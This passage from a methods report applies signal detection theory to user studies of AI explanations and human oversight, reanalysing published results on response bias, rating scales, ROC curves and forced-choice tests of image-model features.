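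Accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups. Compared with the group that had no AI, the response criterion c was 0.19 lower for people who got only a recommendation, 0.34 lower for those who also got an explanation, and 0.21 lower for those who also got exploration tools. It was 0.09 lower for the group that had AI but no recommendation, a difference that could be due to chance. Benk and Miller conclude that recommendations create a "hidden bias" by lowering how much evidence people require before saying yes.

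The shift may be real, but it didn't necessarily make people's judgments worse. The baseline criterion c in the paper's statistical model was 1.16, a strong tendency to say no, and even the largest shift would leave c at 0.82. If half of the trials contained the theme and wrongly saying yes was as bad as wrongly saying no, the best criterion would be 0, and the recommendations moved people closer to it. The paper doesn't report how many trials contained the theme.

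It also doesn't report how Benk and Miller handled rates of 0 and 1, which could matter a great deal with so few trials. With five trials of each kind and the log-linear correction, someone who never said yes would have a c of 1.38. If the average of 1.16 was calculated this way, most people in the group without AI hardly ever said yes.

Benk and Miller also found no main effect of the AI's design on d′, but this is weak evidence that sensitivity was equal. The differences in c had a standard error of 0.06. Because d′ is z(H) minus z(F) and c is half their sum, differences in d′ should have a standard error about twice as large, or 0.12, if errors in the two rates are independent. A real difference of 0.24 in d′ would have had only about an even chance of reaching statistical significance.

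The claim that experts are just as susceptible to the bias has even less support. It rests on the finding that people who knew more about the task had about the same c as people who knew less. To test the claim, Benk and Miller would have needed to compare how much recommendations shifted c in each group.

The study measured how well people made decisions with an AI's help, which is little evidence of whether they understood the AI. The right answer depended on the words, not on the AI's recommendation. A participant who knew nothing about how the AI worked could have copied every recommendation and been right 70% of the time, with a d′ of about 1.05 if the AI made both kinds of error equally often. To measure understanding with the same materials, researchers could ask participants to predict what the AI would recommend for a new set of words.

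### Noticing when the AI is wrong

Someone who oversees an AI system also has to make a yes-no judgment about whether an output is wrong. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) proposes analysing oversight in this way, with errors as the signal.

Sensitivity should be separated from response bias because low sensitivity and a badly placed criterion need different remedies. An overseer who can't recognise errors may need training or better information about the system. One who suspects errors but seldom reports them may need different instructions, or assurance that a false alarm won't count against them. In this setup, an overseer who over-relies on the AI demands too much evidence before reporting an error, so c is too high for the stakes. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* calls such a criterion "too lenient", which makes sense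 only as leniency toward the AI.

In *Beyond AI advice*, Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) applied the idea to ten datasets on tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer and spotting deepfakes. They treated correct advice as the signal and following advice as the yes. When the AI disagreed with their own judgment, people followed its advice 34% of the time if it was correct and 20% if it was wrong. These averages correspond to a d′ of about 0.43 and a c of about +0.63, so people were poor at telling good advice from bad and reluctant to accept either.

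This reluctance made people less accurate. The AI was right in about 62% of these disagreements, so if both kinds of error were equally bad, the best c for people with this sensitivity was about −1.1. With that criterion, they would have been right in about 63% of the disagreements instead of about 52%. These figures are rough because they come from averages over people and tasks that probably differed in both d′ and c.

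Four of the datasets also included explanations, in 16 conditions. Berger and colleagues found no clear overall pattern in how the explanations affected either d′ or c. People may still have understood the explanations, because a person can know exactly which features of a skin lesion led an AI to diagnose cancer but lack the medical knowledge to see that the diagnosis is wrong.

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires effective human oversight of high-risk systems. In *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025), Langer, Lazar and Baum suggest that regulators could test whether overseers detect errors, although this would cost more than a checklist. For unfair outputs, regulators would first have to decide what counts as an error, because definitions of fairness conflict. Suppose a hiring system shortlists equal shares of the men and women who apply,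 but rejects a larger share of the qualified women. If an overseer reports this as unfair, the report counts as a hit if fairness means equal chances for qualified applicants, and as a false alarm if it means equal shares on the shortlist.

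## Rating scales that can be scored and rating scales that cannot

Yes-no answers don't record how confident a participant is. Someone who only suspects that the model flagged the message "You'll regret this, Sam" and someone who is certain of it both answer yes. A rating from 1 (sure the model did not flag it) to 6 (sure it did) records the difference, and researchers can still score it because they know whether the model flagged the message.

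When participants rate how well they understood an explanation, nothing in the study can show whether someone who answered 5 should have answered 2. These ratings therefore can't be scored, although they look the same in a spreadsheet as ratings that can.

### Five criteria in a six-point scale

Signal detection theory treats a rating as several yes-no decisions made at once. A participant with six possible answers needs five cut-offs. Impressions above the highest cut-off get a 6, impressions between the two highest get a 5, and so on down to 1. Researchers can therefore convert the ratings into yes-no answers in five ways, by counting only the 6s as yes, then the 5s and 6s, and so on until only the 1s count as no.

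Bi and Kuesten (2024), in *Thurstonian Scaling for Sensory Discrimination Methods*, give a worked example with 250 items of each kind. If the items were forum messages, the counts would look like this:

| Rating | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unflagged messages | 66 | 29 | 83 | 40 | 17 | 15 |
| Flagged messages | 21 | 10 | 46 | 68 | 37 | 68 |

Counting only the 6s as yes gives 68 hits and 15 false alarms, or rates of 27.2% and 6.0%. Adding the 5s gives 105 hits and 32 false alarms, or 42.0% and 12.8%. Each step down the scale adds more hits and more false alarms, and the formulas for yes-no answers give a d′ and a c at every step.

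| Ratings counted as yes | H | F | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 only | 27.2% | 6.0% | 0.95 | +1.08 |
| 5 and 6 | 42.0% | 12.8% | 0.93 | +0.67 |
| 4 to 6 | 69.2% | 28.8% | 1.06 | +0.03 |
| 3 to 6 | 87.6% | 62.0% | 0.85 | −0.73 |
| 2 to 6 | 91.6% | 73.6% | 0.75 | −1.00 |

Plotting the hit rates against the false-alarm rates gives five points on a curve, called the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. It runs from the bottom left corner, where participants never say yes, to the top right corner, where they always do. Changing the criterion moves a participant along the curve. Higher sensitivity bends the curve towards the top left corner, and when d′ is 0 the curve is the diagonal.

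The area under the curve is the probability that a randomly chosen flagged message got a higher rating than a randomly chosen unflagged one, with ties counting as half. It is 0.5 for someone who can't tell the two kinds apart and 1 for someone who rates every flagged message above every unflagged one. Joining the points in the example with straight lines gives an area of 0.74. This calculation doesn't require assuming that impressions follow bell curves, so the area is useful alongside d′.

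### Checking whether the curves are equally wide

Ratings give five points on the ROC curve, while yes-no answers give only one, which is too few to tell whether flagged messages vary more than unflagged ones. Researchers convert each hit rate and false-alarm rate to a z-score and plot z(H) against z(F). If the distributions for flagged and unflagged messages are both bell-shaped, the points fall on a straight line whose slope is the standard deviation of the unflagged distribution divided by that of the flagged one. The slope is 1 when the two standard deviations are equal.

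In the earlier example, the flagged curve was one and a half times as wide as the unflagged one, so extra caution alone raised a participant's d′ from 1.17 to 1.50. With ratings, the points for both cut-offs would have fallen on a single line with a slope of 0.67, so researchers would have known that the participant's sensitivity had not changed. They could then divide the distance between the curves' centres by the square root of the average of the two variances. The result, d<sub>a</sub>, is 1.18 for this participant wherever the participant puts the cut-off.

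A line fitted through Bi and Kuesten's five points has a slope of about 0.91, which would make the flagged curve about a tenth wider than the unflagged one. Even with 250 items of each kind, chance could easily produce a slope this far from 1, so the equal-width assumption is reasonable here.

A low slope can also come from pooling participants who differ. Suppose an explanation helps half of the participants a great deal and leaves the others guessing, much as the accurate highlighting did in the study by Baer and colleagues. In the pooled data, ratings of flagged messages may spread more widely than ratings of unflagged ones, even though each person's two curves have the same width. Plotting each person's ratings separately can rule this out if each person has rated enough messages.

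### What the extra grades are worth

Bi and Kuesten use all six rating levels to estimate a d′ of 0.92 with a variance of 0.0096. The standard error is therefore about 0.10, and the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.73 to 1.11. Merging the ratings into "no" (1 to 3) and "yes" (4 to 6) raises the variance to about 0.0139, so a yes-no study would need about 360 messages of each kind to be as precise as a six-level rating study with 250 of each.

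Ratings are more precise than yes-no answers because they record how far an impression lay from the cut-off. An infinitely fine scale would lower the variance only to about 0.0088, so a 100-point slider would add little. Ratings also protect a study against extreme criteria for answering yes. If the participants had been so cautious that they would have said yes only where they gave a 6, the variance in a yes-no task would have been about 0.023.

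All these figures assume that the answers are independent, which is doubtful when the same people rate many messages. The advantage disappears if people use only the ends of the scale. Since one person's 5 may be another's 4, researchers should calculate d′ or the area for each participant before averaging, as they would with yes-no answers.

### When the truth also comes in degrees

Researchers can also ask people to predict how active an internal feature is. Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026), in *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, did this with two features of an image model, one that responded to branches and one to water. Participants saw five images, each divided into 16 squares, with the feature's activity marked on each square as low, medium or high. They described what the feature seemed to respond to, then predicted its activity for every square of ten new images.

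The researchers scored the predictions by their correlation with the true activity. The 16 participants averaged 0.51 for branches and 0.63 for water, with standard deviations of 0.15 and 0.31. Most of them had named the right concept, so the wide spread for water suggests that people can know a feature responds to water without being able to predict how strongly it will respond to a given patch of it.

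A correlation ignores response bias, so someone who guesses one grade too high on every square gets the same score as someone who is exactly right. Researchers also can't calculate a correlation for an image in which the feature is inactive everywhere, as it was in six of the 20 images. These are the images that show whether people predict activity where there is none, and seven of the 16 participants recognised that the feature was inactive in all or nearly all of them. An ROC analysis could have included these images by treating highly active squares as the signal and inactive ones as the noise.

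Chiaburu and colleagues started with 21 participants but removed those whose descriptions of both features were missing or very vague, such as "I don't know". This was sensible for validating an automated score, which was their purpose, but in a study of whether people understand an explanation, it would remove the people who did not understand it.

### Ratings without a right answer

*Can AI Help Explain AI?* (2026) tested whether text written by a language model helps people understand charts that explain an AI system. In seven scenarios, 128 participants rated their understanding and trust with and without the text. The text raised perceived understanding by 0.35 points and perceived trust by 0.26, with confidence intervals well above zero.

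The text may have helped people understand the charts. It may also have led them to choose high ratings with less understanding, perhaps because a fluent paragraph made the charts seem less forbidding. When people rate messages, researchers can separate these effects because a lower cut-off raises the ratings of both flagged and unflagged messages, while better understanding widens the gap between them. Self-ratings don't allow this comparison. The same uncertainty affects the paper's finding that people with a master's degree or more gained 0.44 points and others gained 0.30. The more educated group may have learned more, or may only have been more willing to credit the text.

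A researcher can still enter self-ratings into the formulas, with "text" as the signal and "no text" as the noise. The resulting d′ validly measures how far the text shifted the ratings, but not how well anyone can tell two things apart.

### Feeling of understanding against tested understanding

Rozenblit and Keil's illusion of explanatory depth also occurs with AI. According to *Irresponsible Counselors* (2026), participants in a study by Chromik and colleagues felt they understood a model after reading its explanations, but predicted its decisions in new cases poorly. *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI* (2022), a survey of user studies, reports that self-rated understanding consistently fell when people had to apply their understanding. Self-ratings may therefore be higher before a test than after it, and studies that use different orders aren't comparable.

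Self-ratings can also be too low. Most participants in *Better Together?* (2024), a study of how novices discuss AI systems, rated their understanding the same before and after seeing explanations, although they said in their own words that it had improved. The paper suggests that the explanations showed people how much they had been missing. In a similar result described in the 2022 survey, explanations that expose a model's inner workings improved tested understanding but did not significantly change self-rated understanding.

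People can also find an explanation easy and still misunderstand it. In *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword* (2023), people judged explanations easiest when they understood what was stated but did badly on questions about what was left unspecified. For example, a reader might find "The model flags threats aimed at a person" clear and wrongly assume that the model also flags threats aimed at a company.

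*(Im)Paired Programming* (2026), however, found that people's ratings of how well they understood code correlated positively with their scores on questions about it. The participants had written the code with an AI chatbot or with an AI agent that did more of the work. Programmers can see whether their code runs, which may make their self-assessments more accurate than those of people who only read an explanation.

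A low correlation between self-ratings and test scores is also weaker evidence of an illusion than it seems. In the study by Baer and colleagues, self-ratings didn't correlate with accuracy in the groups with 70% and 55% accurate highlighting, but accuracy in those groups hardly varied beyond what chance would produce. Pure guessing on 20 two-way questions would give scores a standard deviation of about 11 percentage points, and the observed values were 13.1 and 12.5. Even people who judged their own understanding perfectly could not have predicted how lucky their guesses would be. The better evidence of an illusion is how many people in these groups said they understood the AI.

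### Two explanations of a plate of food

*Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI* (Buçinca, Lin and colleagues, 2020) is often cited as a warning against self-ratings. Participants saw 24 photographs of meals and decided whether fat made up more than a certain percentage of each meal's nutrients. A simulated AI gave advice that was right 75% of the time. The explanation for its advice was four pictures of similar meals for half of the photographs, and a list of the ingredients it had recognised for the other half. After every question, participants rated the statement "I understand how the AI made this recommendation" from 1 to 5.

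The 65 people who saw explanations rated them 3.84 on average, and the 19 people who got advice without explanations gave an average rating of 3.67. The ratings did not differ significantly between the two types of explanation, but performance did. When the AI was wrong, people gave the right answer 63% of the time with example pictures and 48% of the time with ingredient lists. When the AI was right, they did about equally well with pictures (78%) and lists (81%). If following correct advice counts as a hit and following wrong advice counts as a false alarm, these averages correspond to a d′ of about 1.10 for pictures and 0.83 for lists. People were also somewhat more likely to follow advice, right or wrong, when it came with a list.

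This result shows that self-ratings can miss a difference in how well people use advice, but not that they missed a difference in understanding. In a separate experiment, Buçinca and colleagues tested understanding by asking 183 people to predict the AI's decisions. Accuracy was 64% with either type of explanation, which is consistent with the equal self-ratings. Neither type seems to have taught people much. The researchers told these participants the true fat content of every meal, so anyone who assumed that the AI was always right would have scored at least 75%.

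The case against using preference and trust is stronger. In the decision experiment, 63% of people preferred the AI that listed ingredients, although they caught fewer of its mistakes. Preferences depended on the task, since 62% of people asked to predict the AI's decisions preferred the one that showed pictures. Buçinca and colleagues suggest that people have to study the explanations to make predictions, so they prefer the type that takes less effort. People making their own decisions may instead skip the explanation and defer to an AI that seems competent.

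### Plausibility, confidence and agreement in feature studies

Researchers who describe internal features often ask people how interpretable a feature seems. In *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025), raters answered Yes (scored as 1), Maybe (0.5) or No (0) for 640 displays from each layer of an image model. Some displays showed single neurons, and others showed features extracted by a sparse autoencoder, a method that tries to separate the concepts a neuron mixes together. The raters did not know which kind they were seeing. Both the researchers and 16 people from outside the field rated the features higher than the neurons in every layer.

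Hiding the source stopped the raters from deliberately favouring the features, so the comparison of their impressions is fair. But a Yes means only that a rater saw some pattern, which may not be the one that drives the feature. The scoring also assumes that a Maybe is worth half a Yes, so an average of 0.5 could come from raters who all answered Maybe or from an even split between Yes and No. Researchers could give such ratings a right answer by mixing in random sets of images. They could then calculate how well raters distinguish real features from accidental patterns, but not whether raters interpret the real features correctly.

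*Capability ≠ Interpretability* (Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues, 2026) reports confidence ratings alongside measures of performance. Participants studied a synthetic image, nine photographs and heat maps illustrating one feature. Some then clicked on the part of a new photograph where they expected the feature to be active. Others described the feature in a sentence and rated their confidence in the description from 1 to 5. Software scored how well each description fitted the feature's images and how closely people's descriptions agreed. The study used these tasks instead of the usual choice between two images because people can solve that by elimination.

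| Image model | Confidence | Clicking score (50 = chance) | Fit of descriptions | Agreement between descriptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | 3.68 | 71.0 | 0.259 | 0.433 |
| ViT-B | 3.61 | 86.0 | 0.273 | 0.519 |
| CLIP | 3.51 | 79.7 | 0.266 | 0.440 |
| ViT-S | 3.43 | 80.3 | 0.274 | 0.493 |
| DINOv3 | 3.41 | 79.6 | 0.260 | 0.458 |
| SigLIP | 3.38 | 71.4 | 0.253 | 0.443 |

People were most confident about the features of DINOv2, which came last on clicking and agreement and second to last on fit. A researcher who used confidence to choose the most interpretable model would have picked one of the worst. But DINOv2's confidence lead over ViT-B is only 0.07 points on a five-point scale, so the more robust finding is that confidence ratings hardly reflected a 15-point difference in clicking scores.

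Colin and colleagues still found that confidence correlated with fit (0.34) and agreement (0.30). These figures presumably come from individual features, because the six averages in the table give correlations of about 0.26 and −0.20. Within a model, a confident description may be somewhat more likely to be good, even if average confidence is a poor way to compare models. The evidence is indirect, since the people who rated their confidence did not do the clicking, and the fit score came from another AI model that measures how well text matches an image.

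In *From Input to Output*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) had two specialists rate the plausibility of interpretations that link what activates a feature to what it makes a language model write. For example, a feature might respond to words about cats and make the model more likely to write "cute". The specialists independently rated 40 such interpretations from 1 to 5, and their two ratings were within one point for 92.5% of them. Their weighted kappa was 0.84. Kappa measures agreement beyond chance, with 1 as perfect agreement, and the weighted version penalises large disagreements more. When the specialists had to classify the link as an equivalence, a shift in meaning or a break, they agreed on 70% of the features, with a kappa of 0.58.

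The high kappa shows that two people with similar training can apply the scale in nearly the same way, so an average rating won't depend much on which of them did the rating. Part of the agreement may come from the choice of features, which Liu and colleagues selected to cover low, middle and high scores. Raters agree more easily on such a varied set than on one where most interpretations are about equally good.

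Agreement doesn't show that the interpretations are true. If the examples leave out half of what activates a feature, both specialists will approve the same incomplete description. *The Illusion of Competence* (2024) cites a relevant distinction by Jacovi and Goldberg between plausibility (whether an explanation seems right to users) and faithfulness (whether it reflects the model's reasoning). Low agreement is more informative, because two raters who contradict each other can't both be right. Liu and colleagues tested the part of an interpretation that says what activates the feature. They had a language model write sentences that should activate it and similar ones that should not, then ran both through the model under study, which gave a right answer for every sentence.

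### What subjective ratings are good for

Self-ratings are the natural way to answer some questions about the user. If people report that an explanation was tiring to read, no test score can prove them wrong. In the prediction experiment by Buçinca and colleagues, people rated ingredient lists as more mentally demanding than pictures (2.94 against 2.79 out of 5), although accuracy was the same with both. This matters to designers because people may stop reading explanations they find tiring. Buçinca and colleagues also note that preference and trust may predict whether users will attend to an AI's explanations at all, and recommend collecting such ratings alongside performance measures.

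Ratings of this kind are most useful when people give them under realistic conditions. When Buçinca and colleagues had 11 people think aloud while making decisions about meals, eight preferred the AI with pictures, but most people had the opposite preference when they made the same decisions silently. Talking through each answer probably made them study the explanations more.

### Checking confidence against accuracy

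When people rate their confidence about items with known answers, researchers can also check whether more confident answers are more often correct. In Bi and Kuesten's example, a rating of 4 or more counts as a prediction that the model flagged the message, and the distance from the middle of the scale shows how sure the participant was.

| Ratings | Confidence | Right | Wrong | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
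| 1 and 6 | High | 134 | 36 | 79% |
| 2 and 5 | Medium | 66 | 27 | 71% |
| 3 and 4 | Low | 151 | 86 | 64% |

These participants were right more often when they were confident, so they had some idea of when they knew the answer. The area under a second ROC curve measures this, with right answers as the signal, wrong answers as the noise, and high confidence as the "yes" response. The area is about 0.59, so a right answer had a 59% chance of being given with more confidence than a wrong one, again counting ties as half. An area of 0.5 would mean that confidence was no better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones.

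This area does not show whether people are overconfident. It could stay the same if everyone became equally more confident about their right and wrong answers, even though their confidence would be less justified. To detect overconfidence, researchers need ratings with a numerical meaning, such as "80% sure", which they can compare with the share of answers given that rating that were right. The people who chose 1 or 6 in the example were "sure" but wrong about one time in five, and researchers can't calculate exactly how overconfident they were because "sure" isn't a number. The rise in confidence among Hong and Roth's participants is hard to judge for the same reason.

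Researchers can score even a general self-assessment if they ask for an answer they can check. After a test of 20 messages, they can ask "How many of the 20 do you think you got right?" instead of "How well did you understand the explanation?" A participant who answers 18 but got 11 right has overestimated their score by seven.

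## Forced choice between two or more items

In a forced-choice task, participants see two or more items together and pick the one that has a named property. In the moderation study, they might see "You'll regret this, Sam" beside "Somebody should burn that stadium down" and pick the message that the model flagged. They know that the model flagged exactly one, so they can compare the two messages without deciding how threatening a message must be before the model flags it.

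Psychologists call a forced choice between two items 2-AFC (two-alternative forced choice) and one between m items m-AFC. Some papers use "forced choice" more loosely. *Psychophysical Evaluation of Human Performance in Detecting Digital Face Image Manipulations* (2022) applies it to any task with fixed answers, even if participants see a single item. Readers need to know how many items each trial showed to interpret accuracy, because 76% correct means a d′ of 1.0 with two items and 1.4 in an unbiased yes-no task.

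### The stronger impression wins

Signal detection theory assumes that the participant picks whichever message makes the stronger impression. Impressions of flagged messages follow a bell curve centred on d′, and impressions of unflagged messages follow one centred on 0, both with a standard deviation of 1. The participant is right whenever the flagged impression minus the unflagged one is above zero. This difference averages d′. Its variance is the sum of the two variances, 1 + 1 = 2, so its standard deviation is √2. The share of differences above zero is therefore:

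share correct = Φ(d′ ÷ √2)

Φ is the reverse of z and turns a distance from the centre of the standard bell curve into the area to the left of that point. To get d′ from a score, researchers multiply z(share correct) by √2. A participant with a d′ of 1 gets 76% correct in a forced choice, compared with 69% in an unbiased yes-no task, because two messages provide more evidence than one at the same sensitivity.

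The share correct in an unbiased two-way choice also equals the area under the ROC curve, because both are the probability that a flagged message makes a stronger impression than an unflagged one. In the rating example with 250 messages of each kind, d′ was 0.92 and the area was 0.74. The formula predicts that the same people would choose correctly in 74% of pairs.

Curves of unequal width cause fewer problems in a forced choice than in a yes-no task. The earlier participant whose flagged curve was one and a half times as wide as the unflagged one would be right about 80% of the time in a two-way choice, however cautious they were. That accuracy converts to 1.18, the same value as d<sub>a</sub>.

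The formula assumes that the two impressions vary independently. This is doubtful when the items are nearly identical, such as "I know where you live, Sam, and I'm coming over" with and without "with cake". Anything that makes one message seem more threatening will usually do the same to the other, and this shared variation cancels out when people compare the two. If the impressions correlate at 0.5, a d′ of 1 gives 84% correct instead of 76%. Scores from closely matched pairs are therefore not comparable with scores from random pairs, even after conversion to d′.

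With more than two items, the flagged message must make a stronger impression than every other message. To find how often this happens, take one possible strength for the flagged message's impression, and multiply the likelihood of that strength by the probability that all the other impressions are weaker. Then add up the results for all possible strengths. Christensen gives the formula for m items:

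share correct = ∫ φ(x − d′) Φ(x)<sup>m−1</sup> dx, with x running from −∞ to ∞

Here φ(x − d′) is the height of the flagged curve at strength x, and Φ(x) is the probability that a single unflagged message makes an impression weaker than x. The exponent is m − 1 because m − 1 of the messages are unflagged. With two items, the integral simplifies to Φ(d′ ÷ √2). When d′ is 0, the integral equals the guessing rate, 1 ÷ m. When d′ is 1, participants are right 76% of the time with two items, 63% with three, 55% with four and 49% with five.

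### What happens to the criterion

A cautious participant might think that neither "You'll regret this, Sam" nor the message about the stadium is bad enough for the model to flag, and would say no to both in a yes-no task. In a forced-choice task, they must still pick the one that seems more likely to be flagged, so their caution doesn't affect the score.

This also means that forced choice can't show whether participants know the model's cut-off. Someone who ranks messages in the right order but believes the model flags only death threats will choose correctly in every pair, yet will miss many flagged messages when they see them one at a time. Users who see the model's decisions one at a time, as moderators do, need to know the cut-off, and a yes-no task tests whether they do.

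*HIVE* (Kim, Meister and colleagues, 2021) tested explanations of image classifiers with both kinds of task. In the first, participants saw one prediction with its explanation and judged whether the prediction was correct. In the second, they saw explanations for four possible classes of the same image and picked the correct class. The images in the table showed birds, and the researchers hid the species names so that participants had to rely on the explanations. GradCAM produces a heat map of the regions that influenced an ordinary classifier. BagNet is a classifier that adds up evidence from small regions, and that evidence can be shown as a heat map.

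| | GradCAM | BagNet |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted a correct prediction | 72.4% | 75.6% |
| Accepted a wrong prediction | 67.2% | 57.6% |
| d′ for single predictions | 0.15 | 0.50 |
| c for single predictions | −0.52 | −0.44 |
| Picked the correct class out of four when the model was right | 71.2% | 45.6% |
| Picked the correct class out of four when the model was wrong | 26.4% | 32.0% |

Kim and colleagues attribute the high acceptance of wrong predictions to confirmation bias. The values of c and d′, calculated here from the group averages, show that participants said yes too readily (c) and could hardly tell correct predictions from wrong ones (d′).

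Choosing among four classes removes the first problem. With GradCAM, participants identified the correct class well when the model was right, but no better than the 25% guessing rate when it was wrong. They had probably picked the most convincing heat map, which tended to belong to the class the model had predicted. Kim and colleagues also asked which class the model had predicted, and the results support this explanation. Participants who saw GradCAM answered correctly 69.2% of the time when the model was right and 53.6% when it was wrong. By this report's working definition, this second question tests understanding of the model, while asking for the correct class tests whether people can identify it even when the model is wrong.

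Which method does better also depends on the task. BagNet had the higher d′ for single predictions, but GradCAM did far better in the four-way choice when the model was right. The change of format can't explain this by itself, because participants also made a different kind of comparison. In the first task, they had to separate good explanations from bad ones across different images, and in the second they compared four explanations of one image.

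### Preferring the left or the first item

Participants in a forced-choice task can still favour a position, such as the left side of the screen or the first of two items. *The paired A–Not A design within signal detection theory* calls this position bias, to distinguish it from the criterion bias of yes-no tasks.

Christensen classes forced-choice tasks as free of response bias because consistently preferring one answer changes how well a participant appears to discriminate. But the preference matters because it has this effect. Suppose a participant with a d′ of 1 picks the right-hand message only if it makes an impression at least one unit stronger than the left-hand one does. They will be right 92% of the time when the flagged message is on the left and 50% of the time when it is on the right.

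If the flagged message were always on the left, this participant's position preference would greatly inflate their score. Researchers prevent this by counterbalancing, or putting the target in each position equally often and in random order, but a position preference can still lower the score. With counterbalancing, this participant scores 71%, while someone with the same sensitivity and no preference scores 76%. The usual formula then converts 71% to a d′ of 0.79 instead of 1.

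Scoring by position recovers the right value. Researchers treat "left" as a yes, so that choosing left is a hit when the target is on the left and a false alarm when it is on the right. Then:

d′ = [z(H) − z(F)] ÷ √2

For this participant, z(92%) is 1.41 and z(50%) is 0, so d′ is 1.41/√2, or 1.0. The formula divides by √2 because the participant compares two noisy impressions with each other, rather than comparing one impression with a fixed cut-off.

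Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *OSCAR*, calculate how much sensitivity a study loses by ignoring position. If a judge picks the first of two equally good answers 90% of the time, the judge's estimated sensitivity to small differences in quality falls to about 36% of its true value, even when the orders are perfectly balanced. In general, it falls to about 1 − D² of its true value, where D is the share of first choices minus the share of second choices between equally good items (here 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8). This calculation uses a logistic curve, and the bell curve used in signal detection theory would give 44% instead of 36%. The judges in the paper were language models, but the arithmetic also applies to people. Liu and colleagues recommend recording the order of the items and including it in the statistical model, which has the same effect as scoring by position.

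Some preferences are harder to detect because they change from trial to trial. *The Role of Response Bias in Perceptual Learning* describes a large constant preference as unlikely in forced-choice tasks, but cites evidence that answers depend on earlier trials. In one experiment, observers tended to avoid the position where they had just been correct, and in another they tended to repeat their previous answer. Such habits can cancel out over a session, so scoring by position would not reveal them. Researchers can look for them by checking whether the previous answer helps predict the next one.

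Position preferences may also weaken as the task gets easier. *Adaptive Choice Biases in Mice and Humans* reports that mice favour one side even when they lose rewards by doing so, and that the preference depends strongly on how easily they can tell the items apart. If people do the same, an explanation that helps them a little may also make them rely less on position. An analysis that ignores position would then include both effects in the estimated gain in d′ and overstate it.

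With three or more items, participants can favor each position to a different degree. They also have to choose even when no item seems to fit, and the score doesn't separate these guesses from real recognition. *A mathematical model for distinguishing bias from sensitivity effects* (2013) addresses both problems with a model for tasks in which some trials have no target. In the moderation study, this would mean including sets with no flagged message and allowing the answer "none of these". Participants would then again need a criterion for how strong an impression must be before they pick an item.

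### Predicting what activates part of an image model

Much of the work that uses forced choice to test explanations concerns the individual units of image models. A unit is a small component whose activity researchers can measure for any image. In the usual experiment, participants see images that activate a unit strongly and images that activate it least. They then pick which of two new photographs activates the unit more.

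*Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2020) introduced this design to test feature visualisation, a method that generates synthetic images to activate a unit as strongly as possible. Ten people who were familiar with image models chose correctly 82% of the time (d′ of about 1.3) after seeing synthetic images and 92% of the time (d′ of about 2.0) after seeing ordinary photographs, which the researchers had included only as a baseline. Without examples, participants chose correctly close to 50% of the time.

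A second experiment with 23 people varied the number and kind of examples. Participants were right 73% of the time when shown one photograph that strongly activated the unit, and 91% of the time when shown nine such photographs and nine that activated it least. Borowski and colleagues ran this comparison because several participants in the first experiment had described working by exclusion. If they could recognise the photograph that did not activate the unit, they could pick the other one without knowing what activated the unit.

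The next study, *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* (Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues, 2021), made the two options much more alike. It used two copies of a photograph that strongly activated a unit, with a different part covered in each. Participants had to pick the copy that activated the unit more. They were right 60% of the time without examples and 66% to 68% of the time with them, depending on the type of example. Sensitivity (d′) rose from about 0.36 to about 0.6.

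Always choosing the copy in which the main object was less covered was correct 63% of the time. People who saw no examples were correct 60% of the time, and they may have followed a similar rule because they reasonably assumed that an image model responds to objects.

Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, applied the original design to 767 units in nine models. They collected more than 130,000 responses, of which 76,000 passed their quality checks. With photographs as examples, participants answered correctly about 80% of the time for every model, and few of the differences between models were statistically significant. Newer and larger models were no easier to understand than GoogLeNet, which was almost a decade old. Synthetic images were less helpful than photographs for every model tested with both.

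The 80% figure comes from the easiest possible pairs, in which one photograph was among those that activated the unit most and the other among those that activated it least. For two of the models, the researchers repeated the test with less extreme pairs, first from around the 99th percentile of activity and then from lower percentiles, but kept the examples as extreme as before. Even at the first step, accuracy fell sharply when the examples were photographs and dropped close to 50% when they were synthetic images. Some units that had been easy to judge became much harder than others.

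The explanations had not changed, so the drop came from the test items. Testing only the extremes is like pairing death threats with cake recipes in the moderation study. Success on such pairs shows that people have learned something about what the model flags, but not whether they could predict its decision on an ordinary rude message. The harder pairs test understanding better because most images a model processes are not extreme.

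Both later studies removed participants who seemed to be clicking without looking. The 2021 study excluded anyone who chose the same side every time, and the 2023 study excluded anyone who chose the same position in more than 90% of trials. These rules don't correct for milder position preferences. A participant with a d′ of 1 who chose the upper image 80% of the time would stay in the data and score 66%, instead of the 76% they would score without that preference.

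Participants may also be able to do this task by matching images on overall similarity. Klindt, Sanborn and colleagues (2023), in *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems*, replaced human participants with software that measures how similar two images look. It compared each new image with nine strongly activating examples and picked the one with the closest match. The software often achieved near-perfect scores, although it could not work out which property the nine examples shared. If a unit responds to feathers and all the examples show birds on grass, a participant who thinks it responds to grass will still pick the right photograph when the other option shows a car.

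### When chance is not 50%

In *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, Colin and colleagues tested whether exclusion inflates the scores. They repeated the task for two of the nine models but replaced the strongly activating examples with photographs from the middle of the ranking, around the 25,000th of 50,000, which give little or no information about what activates the unit. They kept the least activating examples on the screen. If the task measured only whether people knew what activates the unit, participants should have been right half the time.

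| | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/32 |
|---|---|---|
| Score with informative examples (2023) | 83% | 80% |
| Score with uninformative examples (2026) | 60.0% | 53.6% |
| Difference in percentage points | 23 | 26 |
| d′ with informative examples | 1.35 | 1.19 |
| d′ with uninformative examples | 0.36 | 0.13 |
| Difference in d′ | 0.99 | 1.06 |

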